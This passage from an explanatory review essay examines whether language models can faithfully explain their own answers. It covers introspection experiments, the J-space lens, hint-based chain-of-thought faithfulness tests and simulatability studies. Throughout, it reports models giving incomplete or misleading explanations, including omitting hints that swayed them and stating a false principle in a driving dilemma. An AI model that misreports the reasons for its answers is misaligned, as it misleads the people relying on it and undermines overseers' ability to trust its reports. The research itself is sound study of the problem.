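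Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, and a long chain of thought hardly helped. Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to interpret Qwen's activations just before it gave its recommendation. The second model's output was "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk", and in 5 of 6 that ended in "drive". On unrelated text, its output was "walk" only 17 percent of the time. But for activations from the start of the response, its output was "walk" in just 6 of the 16 runs, so this small experiment does not establish that the answer came before the reasoning.

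### What the view predicts

If a model constructs its explanations from the visible text, they should look the same whether or not the reason they give determined the answer. Suppose the employer collects two groups of rejected applications. All the candidates have two years of experience where the advertisement asks for five, and all the files contain an earlier reviewer's unfavourable note. In one group, the answer changes to "Yes" if the candidate is given more experience, but not if the note is removed. In the other, it changes only if the note is removed. If the view is correct, the model will cite the lack of experience equally often in both groups, and with equal confidence. A different model shown the same documents and the same "No" should also explain the decision just as accurately.

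Correct explanations are not enough to refute the view, because the reason a person would give is often the one that determined the model's answer. A difference between the two groups that the visible text cannot explain would count against the view. Eftekharizadeh's 2026 experiment uses planted cues to look for such a difference.

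## The view that models have narrow but real access to their own states

Researchers who hold this view accept that models often invent explanations. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* provides some of the main evidence for the view and describes failures of introspection as the norm. But a model that invents most of its self-reports may still base a few on its internal states. To show this, an experimenter needs a fact about the model that the model can report but nobody could work out from the visible text.

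### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues looked for such facts in a model's behaviour. They described a question to a model and asked it to predict a property of the answer it would give. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should predict that the second character of its response would be "u". They also asked models whether their answer would be even, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to make these predictions without a chain of thought.

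Asking for a property of the answer prevents a shortcut. If the question were "What would you answer?", the model could ignore the hypothetical wording and just answer.

Without special training, the models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them, training each finished model further on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and then tested it on sets of questions left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

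That alone would not show privileged access, because the model might have learned about its own habits from the examples. So they also trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples were the first model's only source of knowledge about itself, the two models should predict that behaviour equally well.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
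|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicts its own answers better than the other model does, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the gap. Too little training does not explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's answers stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2 percent. But the older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting its own answers.

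Two further results are harder to explain by memorised habits. The first concerns probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. If it has access to these probabilities, it should say "a" 70 percent of the time when asked for the second character of its answer. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. Even so, in one such test, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. GPT-4o and Llama trained on each other's behaviour improved much less, with an error of 21.3 in the same comparison.

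For the second result, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself. They trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time, so they had shifted towards the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself: its lower layers work out the answer it would give, and its higher layers then work out the property of that answer, much as they would for a two-step question about Olympic hosts. This would explain why models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of their own response. A single forward pass can simulate one word but hardly a whole review. Training in self-prediction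 also did not clearly improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, or on coordinating with a copy of the same model.

Song and colleagues, who found no privileged access in judgements of grammar, have two doubts about these results. The models needed fine-tuning before they showed the effect strongly, and the comparison did not control for how similar the models were. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways. A model may predict itself well only because no other model is as similar to it, in which case a nearly identical model would predict it almost as well.

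According to Lindsey, a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, which helps it predict itself, but it need not be aware of how it is processing anything. Lindsey would call this ability self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

Self-simulation would still be useful to the employer whose model rejected a candidate, because the model could check its own explanation by working out whether it would still say "No" if the candidate had six years of experience or if the earlier reviewer's note were missing. But while models seem to have some ability to predict what they will say, they seem less able to predict what will change their answers. They had no advantage in predicting the effect of hints, or of a challenge such as "Are you sure?". When Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer after such a challenge,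 it was right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour.

### Reporting the weights behind a decision

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues tested more directly whether models can report the grounds of a decision. As Lindsey summarises it, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to randomly generated weights, one for each attribute of the options. The models could then state those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports.

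The random weights are the important part of the design. A model that says experience matters more than spelling in a job application may only be repeating what most employers think. But if it had learned to give spelling three times the weight of experience, common sense and imitation of human explanations would both lead to the wrong report. The model also could not infer the weights from its past choices, because the conversation contained none. Anything it knew about them had to come from the changes that training had made to the network.

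Lindsey also cites work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky decisions. The models described their attitude to such decisions as risk-seeking when asked.

Unlike reports about second characters or even numbers, these reports are about reasons. But they describe how a model generally chooses, and an employer usually wants to know what decided one case. A model that generally gives most weight to experience could still have rejected this particular candidate because of the note. The model might also have learned from its fine-tuning examples both to choose by certain weights and to describe itself as having them, without consulting the weights it uses when it describes them. Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection excludes anything that follows from the training data. The weights can in principle be worked out from the fine-tuning examples, so knowing them would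 not count.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey tested models' reports about temporary states by creating those states with a technique called concept injection. The first step is to find a pattern of activations that represents a concept. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. The difference is a vector, or list of numbers, that roughly represents what is special about bread. Adding this vector to the model's activations while it processes unrelated text makes the network compute as though the concept of bread were active.

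The experimenters told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Sham trials, in which nothing is injected, show how often a model answers yes anyway.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it noticed something, named the right concept, and did so before mentioning the concept in any other way. The last condition matters because an injected vector also affects what the model writes. A model that has already written about loaves, for example, could infer the injection from its own text. A model that reports the injection at the very start of its answer has no such text to infer it from.

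Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials with the best layer and strength of injection. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Opus 4 performed similarly. Other Claude models did worse, and their success rates did not closely match their general ability. Across 100 sham trials, the production models (those released to the public) never claimed to detect anything.

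The rate of false alarms depended heavily on training. Lindsey also tested variants of the same models trained to avoid refusing requests, and some of these often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Models trained only to predict text also raised false alarms fairly often, and none of them detected injections more often than it raised false alarms.

Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often when Lindsey injected the vectors while asking it unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This is evidence against the explanation that the vectors disturb the model enough to turn any "no" into a "yes". The model also still detected 18 percent of injections when Lindsey told it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. This instruction gave it another way to talk about bread, in case the vector only made it more likely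 to do so and claiming to detect a thought was the quickest way.

The failures show how narrow the ability is. With "ocean" injected, the model once said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could overwhelm its answers. With "vegetables" injected, it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it instead of answering the question. Detection also depended on explaining the experiment to the model. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of "yes" from 20 to 42 percent, but just two of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

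Even successful reports included details the test could not verify, such as that the thought felt intrusive or stood out unnaturally. Lindsey thinks these details may be made up. Later experiments also raise doubts about how much of the concept itself the model detects.

### Putting words in the model's mouth

Lindsey's other main experiment is closer to the employer's "Why?", because Lindsey asked models about an answer already in the conversation. The prompt contained a sentence and a request for the word it brought to mind. Lindsey then wrote the model's reply, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say that or if it was an accident. Models usually said it was an accident.

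The models could have reached this verdict from the text alone, since "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a painting. To test whether they also used their earlier activations, Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the planted reply. The visible conversation was the same, but Opus 4.1 disowned the word much less often.

In control tests, injecting the vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so a general disturbance is not enough. Injecting "bread" after the planted reply, while the model read the question about it, did not work either. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection had not simply overwritten what it had read. The model apparently compared the planted reply with something it had computed earlier, possibly a prediction of what it was about to say.

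Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed it to some degree. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly over halfway through the layers, while detecting an injected thought worked best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than a single faculty behind all their self-reports.

This is probably the best evidence that a model answering a later question can access the state behind an earlier answer. It also supports the rival view, because when Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own, it invented a reason why the word had come to mind. Its judgement that it had meant the word did draw on its internal state, but an employer reading such a reply couldn't tell which part was invented.

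### The Jacobian lens

Neither experiment shows which states, in general, a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by locating the part of a model's activations that it is ready to put into words. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues borrow the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of these processes can access, and a person can then talk about it, reason with it or keep it in mind. They apply only the functional part of this theory to language models and take no position on whether models have experiences.

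Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a given set of activations tends to make the model say, now or later. It works in four steps:

1. Take the activations at one layer and one position in a text, and calculate how a tiny change in them would alter the last layer's activations at that position and at all later ones. The result is a table of rates of change called a Jacobian matrix.
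2. Do the same at many positions in 1,000 different texts and average the tables. A single text would mix up a concept's usual effect on the model's words with its effect in that particular text.
3. Multiply the activations of interest by the average table. This estimates what they would contribute to the last layer in a typical context.
4. Apply the network's normal final step to the result and rank the tokens by probability. Those at the top are the lens's reading.

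In symbols, for layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, norm rescales a list of numbers, W_U converts the rescaled list into a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens, which ignores any difference in format between a middle layer and the last one. The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference, so it can be used to read earlier layers.

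The lens also gives every token its own vector, a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that token. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for everything that can be built by adding together a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Its contents are readable only from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end, where the activations turn into a prediction of the next token.

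### Naming a concept in one word

To test whether reports depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it in one word. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens ranked "Soccer" highly. When they replaced the lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby, the model reported thinking of rugby.

This is almost guaranteed, because the lens picks out vectors by their effect on the model's words. In a more informative test, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors by Lindsey's method, without the lens, and split each one into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. They then swapped one concept for another using each part separately, scaled to the same strength, and counted how often the new concept was among the model's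 five most likely outputs.

| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

Even the 5 percent effect seems to have worked through the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues held the concept's J-space values at their original level, so that later layers could not copy the new concept into the J-space, the effect fell to zero. So most of what the network represents about soccer has hardly any direct influence on whether it says "soccer" when asked.

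A version of Lindsey's question about injected thoughts gave similar results. Injecting the lens vector for "lightning" while the model read the user's message led it to report lightning later, at the point in its reply where it named the thought. Injecting only the part of a concept inside the J-space worked almost as well as injecting the pure vectors, while injecting the part outside rarely worked.

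Such a report requires information to move from the position where it arose to the position where the model produces the report. Attention moves it through many small units called heads. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 percent of heads in the relevant layers that best relay the contents of the J-space. Switching these heads off cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 percent, while switching off the same number of other heads did not lower it. The heads are therefore a plausible route from the cached activations described earlier to a self-report.

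### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The J-space also contains intermediate reasoning steps that the model never writes. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

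Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 percent of the network's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. If that were the case, both swaps should work at the same depth.

In another of their examples, the prompt listed a series of choices between A and B, ending with A, and stated that the latest result had made the model either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and reply with a single character. After a happy result, the lens showed words such as "repeat", and the model answered "A". After a sad one, it showed words such as "switch", and the model answered "B". Swapping these contents between the two prompts reversed both answers. So the model held the consideration behind its one-letter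 answer in a form that it could have put into words.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position across a range of layers. The heaviest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Performance on mathematics problems fell much more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write a chain of thought, presumably because the written steps held the intermediate results instead. If so, the J-space matters most when the user has no reasoning to read.

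### Processing outside the J-space

Many other abilities hardly depended on the J-space. With the strongest lens vectors removed, the model could still write fluently, classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find an answer in a passage and answer multiple-choice knowledge questions.

A model can use the same information through the J-space for one purpose and without it for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones.

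So if someone asked the model why it had continued in Spanish, and it replied that the passage was in Spanish, the reply would be true. But the model would have based that reply on a different representation from the one that kept its writing in Spanish. A model can therefore give a correct explanation that draws on an internal state but doesn't describe the process that produced its output.

Line length is an even clearer example. When a text has line breaks at a regular width, the model breaks its own lines at about the right place, which requires some count of characters. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this, and changing any count there from the forties to the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". The same change now made it answer "65". The model could report the count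 when asked, but it was the question that brought the count into the J-space.

### From having access to giving a report

These experiments show what a model could say, but it may say something else in ordinary use. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of a reply that committed it to the option it had not preferred. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared far more strongly in the J-space than when the reply named its preferred option. In 88 percent of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had been given.

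Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-space contained an objection that the model did not state. A reader would have seen only a confident argument for the wrong option. The result fits the view that models construct explanations to suit the visible answer, even when they have access to something that contradicts it.

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a reading of "experience", "five" and "two" would not show which number belonged to the candidate. Some readings make no sense to the researchers. Swaps also worked poorly for small numbers, either because the model calculates with them outside the J-space or because their lens vectors do not match the form the model uses.

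The comparison with the brain is looser than the word "workspace" implies. In the brain, recurrent loops keep information active in the workspace and send it back to the specialised processes. A transformer has no such loops within a forward pass, and Gurnee and colleagues did not find clearly separate processes competing for access to the workspace. They did find something like the sudden commitment that the theory predicts. When they gave the model a blend of two country names, activations in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from the start of the workspace layers they settled sharply on one country. It is unclear whether this is the same phenomenon as in the brain. For the trustworthiness of self-reports, any resemblance to people matters less than the J-space's effect on both what models say and how they reason.

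### What a model should be able to report

Gurnee and colleagues propose that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the question calls for, and bypasses it when the processing is routine. If so, a model should often be able to report the concepts it reasoned with, such as the spider or the decision to switch. It should be unable to report routine procedures, such as how it kept to a line width. This would also explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 but misdescribed how it had done so.

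The spider question could be used to test the prediction against the after-the-fact view. Suppose a researcher replaces "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state, gets the answer "6", and then asks the model which animal it had in mind. The visible text mentions an animal that spins webs, so a model that works only from the text should say a spider and perhaps apologise for the wrong number. A model with access to its earlier state should sometimes say an ant. The one-word naming tests are similar, but in those, researchers ask the model to name the concept itself before it has given an answer that needs explaining.

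Whether the model can tell the employer why it answered "No" depends largely on how it reached that answer. If it worked out that the candidate was three years short and used that result to decide, "inexperienced" probably passed through the J-space, and the model would have a real chance of reporting it. But a model can also sort applications into good and bad much as it sorts film reviews into positive and negative, which it can do with most of its J-space removed. In that case, it may have no reportable reason, and whatever it said about the five years would come from rereading the advertisement.

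Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, so defenders of this view could excuse any false explanation as the result of automatic processing. To rule that out, a researcher would first have to show, by swapping concepts and checking whether the answer changes, that the reason was in the J-space and affected the answer. Only then could the researcher ask the model to explain itself.

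## The view that short explanations are incomplete rather than false

A model that cites only a candidate's lack of experience may be giving a true reason for its answer, even if an earlier reviewer's note also influenced it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that such omissions are unavoidable in language models' explanations. A network reaches its answer through many parallel operations, but an explanation is a single string of words, so writing one requires selection and compression. If an explanation omits a hint, the hint may have been lost in that compression, and the reasons given may still be real.

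Part of this dispute is about what "unfaithful" means. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* uses the word for any reasoning text that leaves out information relevant to the decision, which is what "incomplete" means here. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that the prompt should affect the answer only through the written reasoning. Its typical example of a failure is a hint that changes the answer but leaves the reasoning almost unchanged. There is also a factual question of whether the stated reasons still helped produce the answer when the model left the hint out of its reasoning.

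### Cases that fail one test and pass another

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual hint test on three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions that take several steps to answer, and each hint pointed to an option the model had not chosen by itself. There were three kinds of hint:

- a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is, for example, A
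- metadata tags that give the answer
- black squares, which mark the correct option in four worked examples and the suggested option in the real question.

The analysis included only cases in which the model switched to the suggested option, so the hint had probably made a difference. A second model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. The chain of thought did not acknowledge it in at least 80 percent of cases, and in close to 100 percent for the tags and the squares.

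Zaman and Srivastava then ran two other tests on these supposedly unfaithful cases. In one, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In the other, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its direct answer changed. A chain of thought passes the second test if forgetting any one of its steps changes the direct answer.

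The results varied widely between models. With the professor's hint, Llama 3.2 3B passed the first test in roughly 20 to 40 percent of the flagged cases. It passed the second in more than half of the flagged cases that Zaman and Srivastava could test, including 47 of 56 on one set of questions. On the same set, Gemma 3 4B passed neither test in any of its 83 cases.

These results are evidence that reasoning which omits a hint can still affect the answer. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached the answer. The first test shows only that the text affects the answer in some way, and a chain of thought can pass the second even if only one of its several steps matters.

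### A hint that works through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava's third method, causal mediation analysis, separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. The hint can act on the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let x be the question and c the chain of thought the model writes for it. With the hint added, these become x_h and c_h. If p(x, c) is the probability the model gives to the suggested option after reading x and c, the two effects are:

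direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Zaman and Srivastava measured the direct effect by showing the model the hint along with reasoning it had written without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the prompt and gave the model reasoning it had written with the hint present. They used only reasoning that did not mention the hint.

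With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, and it was sometimes larger than the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger for the metadata tags, which give the answer away, while the indirect effect was usually larger for the black squares. For Qwen3 32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of the tags was negative, meaning that the reasoning made the suggested option less likely.

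In one of their examples, the question is what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model wrote that the path must be complete, and answered "closed". With tags pointing to "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed, and answered "open". If that sentence helped to produce the answer, the stated reason was a real cause of it. But the model presumably wrote "unobstructed" because of the tags, which the explanation leaves out. "Incomplete" is a fair description, although the missing part is the most important one for a reader who wants to know what went wrong.

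This evidence covers reasoning that comes before an answer. An explanation written after a direct answer can't have influenced it, so its indirect effect is zero by definition. The argument about compression still applies to such explanations, but the mediation result doesn't support them.

### Drawing more samples

If compression is what removes the hint, another attempt at the same question might keep it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore sampled 128 responses to each hinted question and calculated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k responses acknowledges the hint:

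faithful@k = average over questions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the suggested option, and c, which earlier stood for the chain of thought, is now the number of those that acknowledge the hint. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that none of k responses picked at random from the n acknowledges the hint.

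For example, if 10 responses switch to the suggested option and two of them mention the hint, faithful@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five responses from the ten and 56 ways to pick five from the eight that omit the hint, so faithful@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. A batch of five will probably include at least one response that mentions the hint, even though eight of the ten omit it.

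With the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B reached about 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the tag and square hints, drawing more samples made almost no difference for the small models. Among the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B passed 0.8 with the professor's hint when k went up to 32, and Qwen3 32B improved with each of the three hints.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. That seems too strong, because their experiment didn't make any explanation longer. They considered asking for longer ones, but models may stop early anyway, and forcing them to continue may make them behave unnaturally. Each sample is a new chain of thought followed by a new answer, so 16 samples are 16 separate decisions, not 16 accounts of the same one. If the twelfth sample mentions the professor, that shows the model can do so, but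 not why the first sample didn't or whether the reasons in the first were true.

Zaman and Srivastava discuss the objection that faithful@k might just pick out lucky runs. They reply that chance could not explain why the score rises steadily with k, or why it rises for one hint and stays flat for the others. But the score has to rise with k whenever some responses acknowledge the hint and others don't. A model that mentioned the professor at random in 13 percent of its responses would score about 0.9 at k = 16. If it mentioned the tags at random in 0.1 percent, it would score less than 0.02, which looks flat. Different base rates are therefore enough to explain both curves. Zaman and Srivastava read the flat curves as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness, so by their measure, the less charitable view is better supported for two of the three hints, at least in small models.

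The model that judged the responses was also unreliable. When Zaman and Srivastava checked 100 of its verdicts by hand, only 36 percent of the acknowledgements it had found were real, and it had missed 69 percent of the real ones. It also reported an acknowledgement in 11 percent of the responses that had none. At that rate, 16 responses with no acknowledgement would produce at least one false positive about 85 percent of the time, if the errors were independent. False positives must have been rarer for the tags and the squares, since those scores stayed low, but they may have inflated the score for the professor's hint.

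An employer usually reads one explanation. If faithful@1 is 0.2 and an earlier reviewer's note swayed the decision, that explanation will probably not mention the note, even if the model might have mentioned it on another attempt. The employer would do better to remove the note and run the application again.

### Judging explanations by what they predict

A model could pass any test of completeness by listing everything in the file, but the employer would learn very little from the list. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) examines this tension between concise and comprehensive explanations in 75 models, and how a model could game the usual measures. In that study, larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure used.

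In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. If a model's explanation for rejecting a candidate is that they had two years of experience instead of five, an observer should expect it to accept a similar candidate with six. This kind of usefulness is called simulatability.

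They also wanted a new test because recent models no longer seemed to follow planted hints. Anthropic had stopped using the hint test for this reason. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about a project at Redwood Research, disputes that recent models have stopped following hints. In that project, an automated research system ran the test on 30 models, and every one of them sometimes switched to a wrong answer that a hint suggested. The newest GPT-5.6 models did so more often than most and rarely acknowledged it. The post also reports that DeepSeek R1's measured faithfulness depended heavily on which model judged it. So the hint test still works on current models, but simulatability has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether a passage counts as a mention of the hint.

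Mayne and colleagues measured it as follows:

1. A model answers a yes-or-no question about a described case, such as whether an employee is likely to leave the company soon, and gives an explanation.
2. The researchers pick a second case from the same dataset that differs from the first in no more than two features, such as salary and length of service.
3. A language model acting as the predictor sees the first case, the answer to it, and the second case. It predicts the first model's answer to the second case, once with the explanation and once without it.
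4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

They then calculate the normalised simulatability gain from the predictor's accuracy with the explanation (A_with) and without it (A_without):

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

If accuracy is 0.70 without the explanations and 0.80 with them, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33, which means the explanations eliminated a third of the predictor's errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

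*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already pointed out that observers may predict a model's answers from their own knowledge of the world and ignore the explanation. Subtracting their accuracy without the explanation deals with this problem. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which explanations that people found convincing were no better for prediction.

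Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, four of them among the 18, served as predictors. Every model's explanations made the predictors more accurate, removing from 11 percent of their errors for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, removing about 35 percent of their errors. Among the commercial models, larger ones did not do consistently better.

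The mean gain varied widely by topic, from 43 percent for questions about diabetes to only 6 percent for moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30 percent, so an observer would have predicted its choices better without its explanations.

The explanations in this experiment were fairly short. For the Qwen 3 models, they averaged 135 words, compared with 722 for the chain of thought, and predictors did better with the explanations. This supports the view that a short explanation can keep the useful content, perhaps because the model had to pick out what mattered. But the result may not hold for an explanation of ten words. Mayne and colleagues also varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, so some explanations came before the answer and could have influenced it.

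### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading it. (The conference page for *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses the stronger phrase "egregiously misleading".) Between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 6 to 9 percent for most others. The count doesn't exclude cases where the predictors were also wrong without the explanation, so some explanations may have failed to correct a mistake rather than caused one. Some models also answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice, and no explanation could make those answers predictable. For Qwen3 32B, this inconsistency alone would limit the gain to 78 percent, but the actual gain was only 36 percent.

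Some of these failures are hard to describe as omissions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved, again killing the men. The victims' gender could explain both choices, but the principle explains only the first, so the model seems to have given a false reason as well as omitting the true one. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

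Models showed little sign of generally concealing the influence of sensitive characteristics. Explanations of income predictions were no more likely to be highly misleading when the two cases differed in a person's race, sex or age. Technical features were more often the problem. In the cancer questions, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead when the two cases differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have trouble describing their use of such features.

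### Useful without introspection

A model does not need to introspect to write an explanation that helps with prediction, since an outsider's guess from the same documents might help just as much. Even an explanation that contains little information might help. Without explanations, the predictors expected too many changes. When the model gave the same answer to the second case as to the first, they wrongly predicted a different one 17 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 20 percent when they had explanations. A confident defence of the first answer might have caused some of this drop just by making the model seem unlikely to change its answer.

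Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
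| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

An outsider's explanation provided about nine tenths of the benefit. So any capable model that saw the question and the answer could have supplied most of what made these explanations useful, as we would expect on the after-the-fact view.

The remaining advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points is small but statistically reliable, and it appears in every family. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. Their explanations were equally plausible, but GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, whereas Sonnet mentioned a low salary, a junior position, age and education. The two models then disagreed about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors got this second answer right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

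Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. Some of it may come from the chain of thought, which the model, unlike an outsider, can consult when it explains itself. The chain of thought probably does not account for all of the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models are not reasoning models and still had one. With reasoning switched off, the advantage was 3.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.9 points for GPT-5.2, though the second figure is imprecise.

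Even so, a model can know facts about itself without introspecting. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that a model may have learned facts about its own behaviour during training, such as that it usually gives salary a lot of weight. Repeating such a fact would help an observer, and would often be true of the case at hand. The comparison also excluded models from the same family, so it cannot rule out that a very similar model would explain the answers just as well. Song and colleagues raised the same doubt about self-prediction.

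## Whether an explanation uses the computation that produced the answer

The after-the-fact view and the limited-access view disagree about whether a network explaining a particular answer uses what caused that answer, regardless of what the model may know about its general habits. To test this, a researcher needs an answer with a known cause and must then look for that cause inside the network while it writes the explanation.

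### A planted expert opinion

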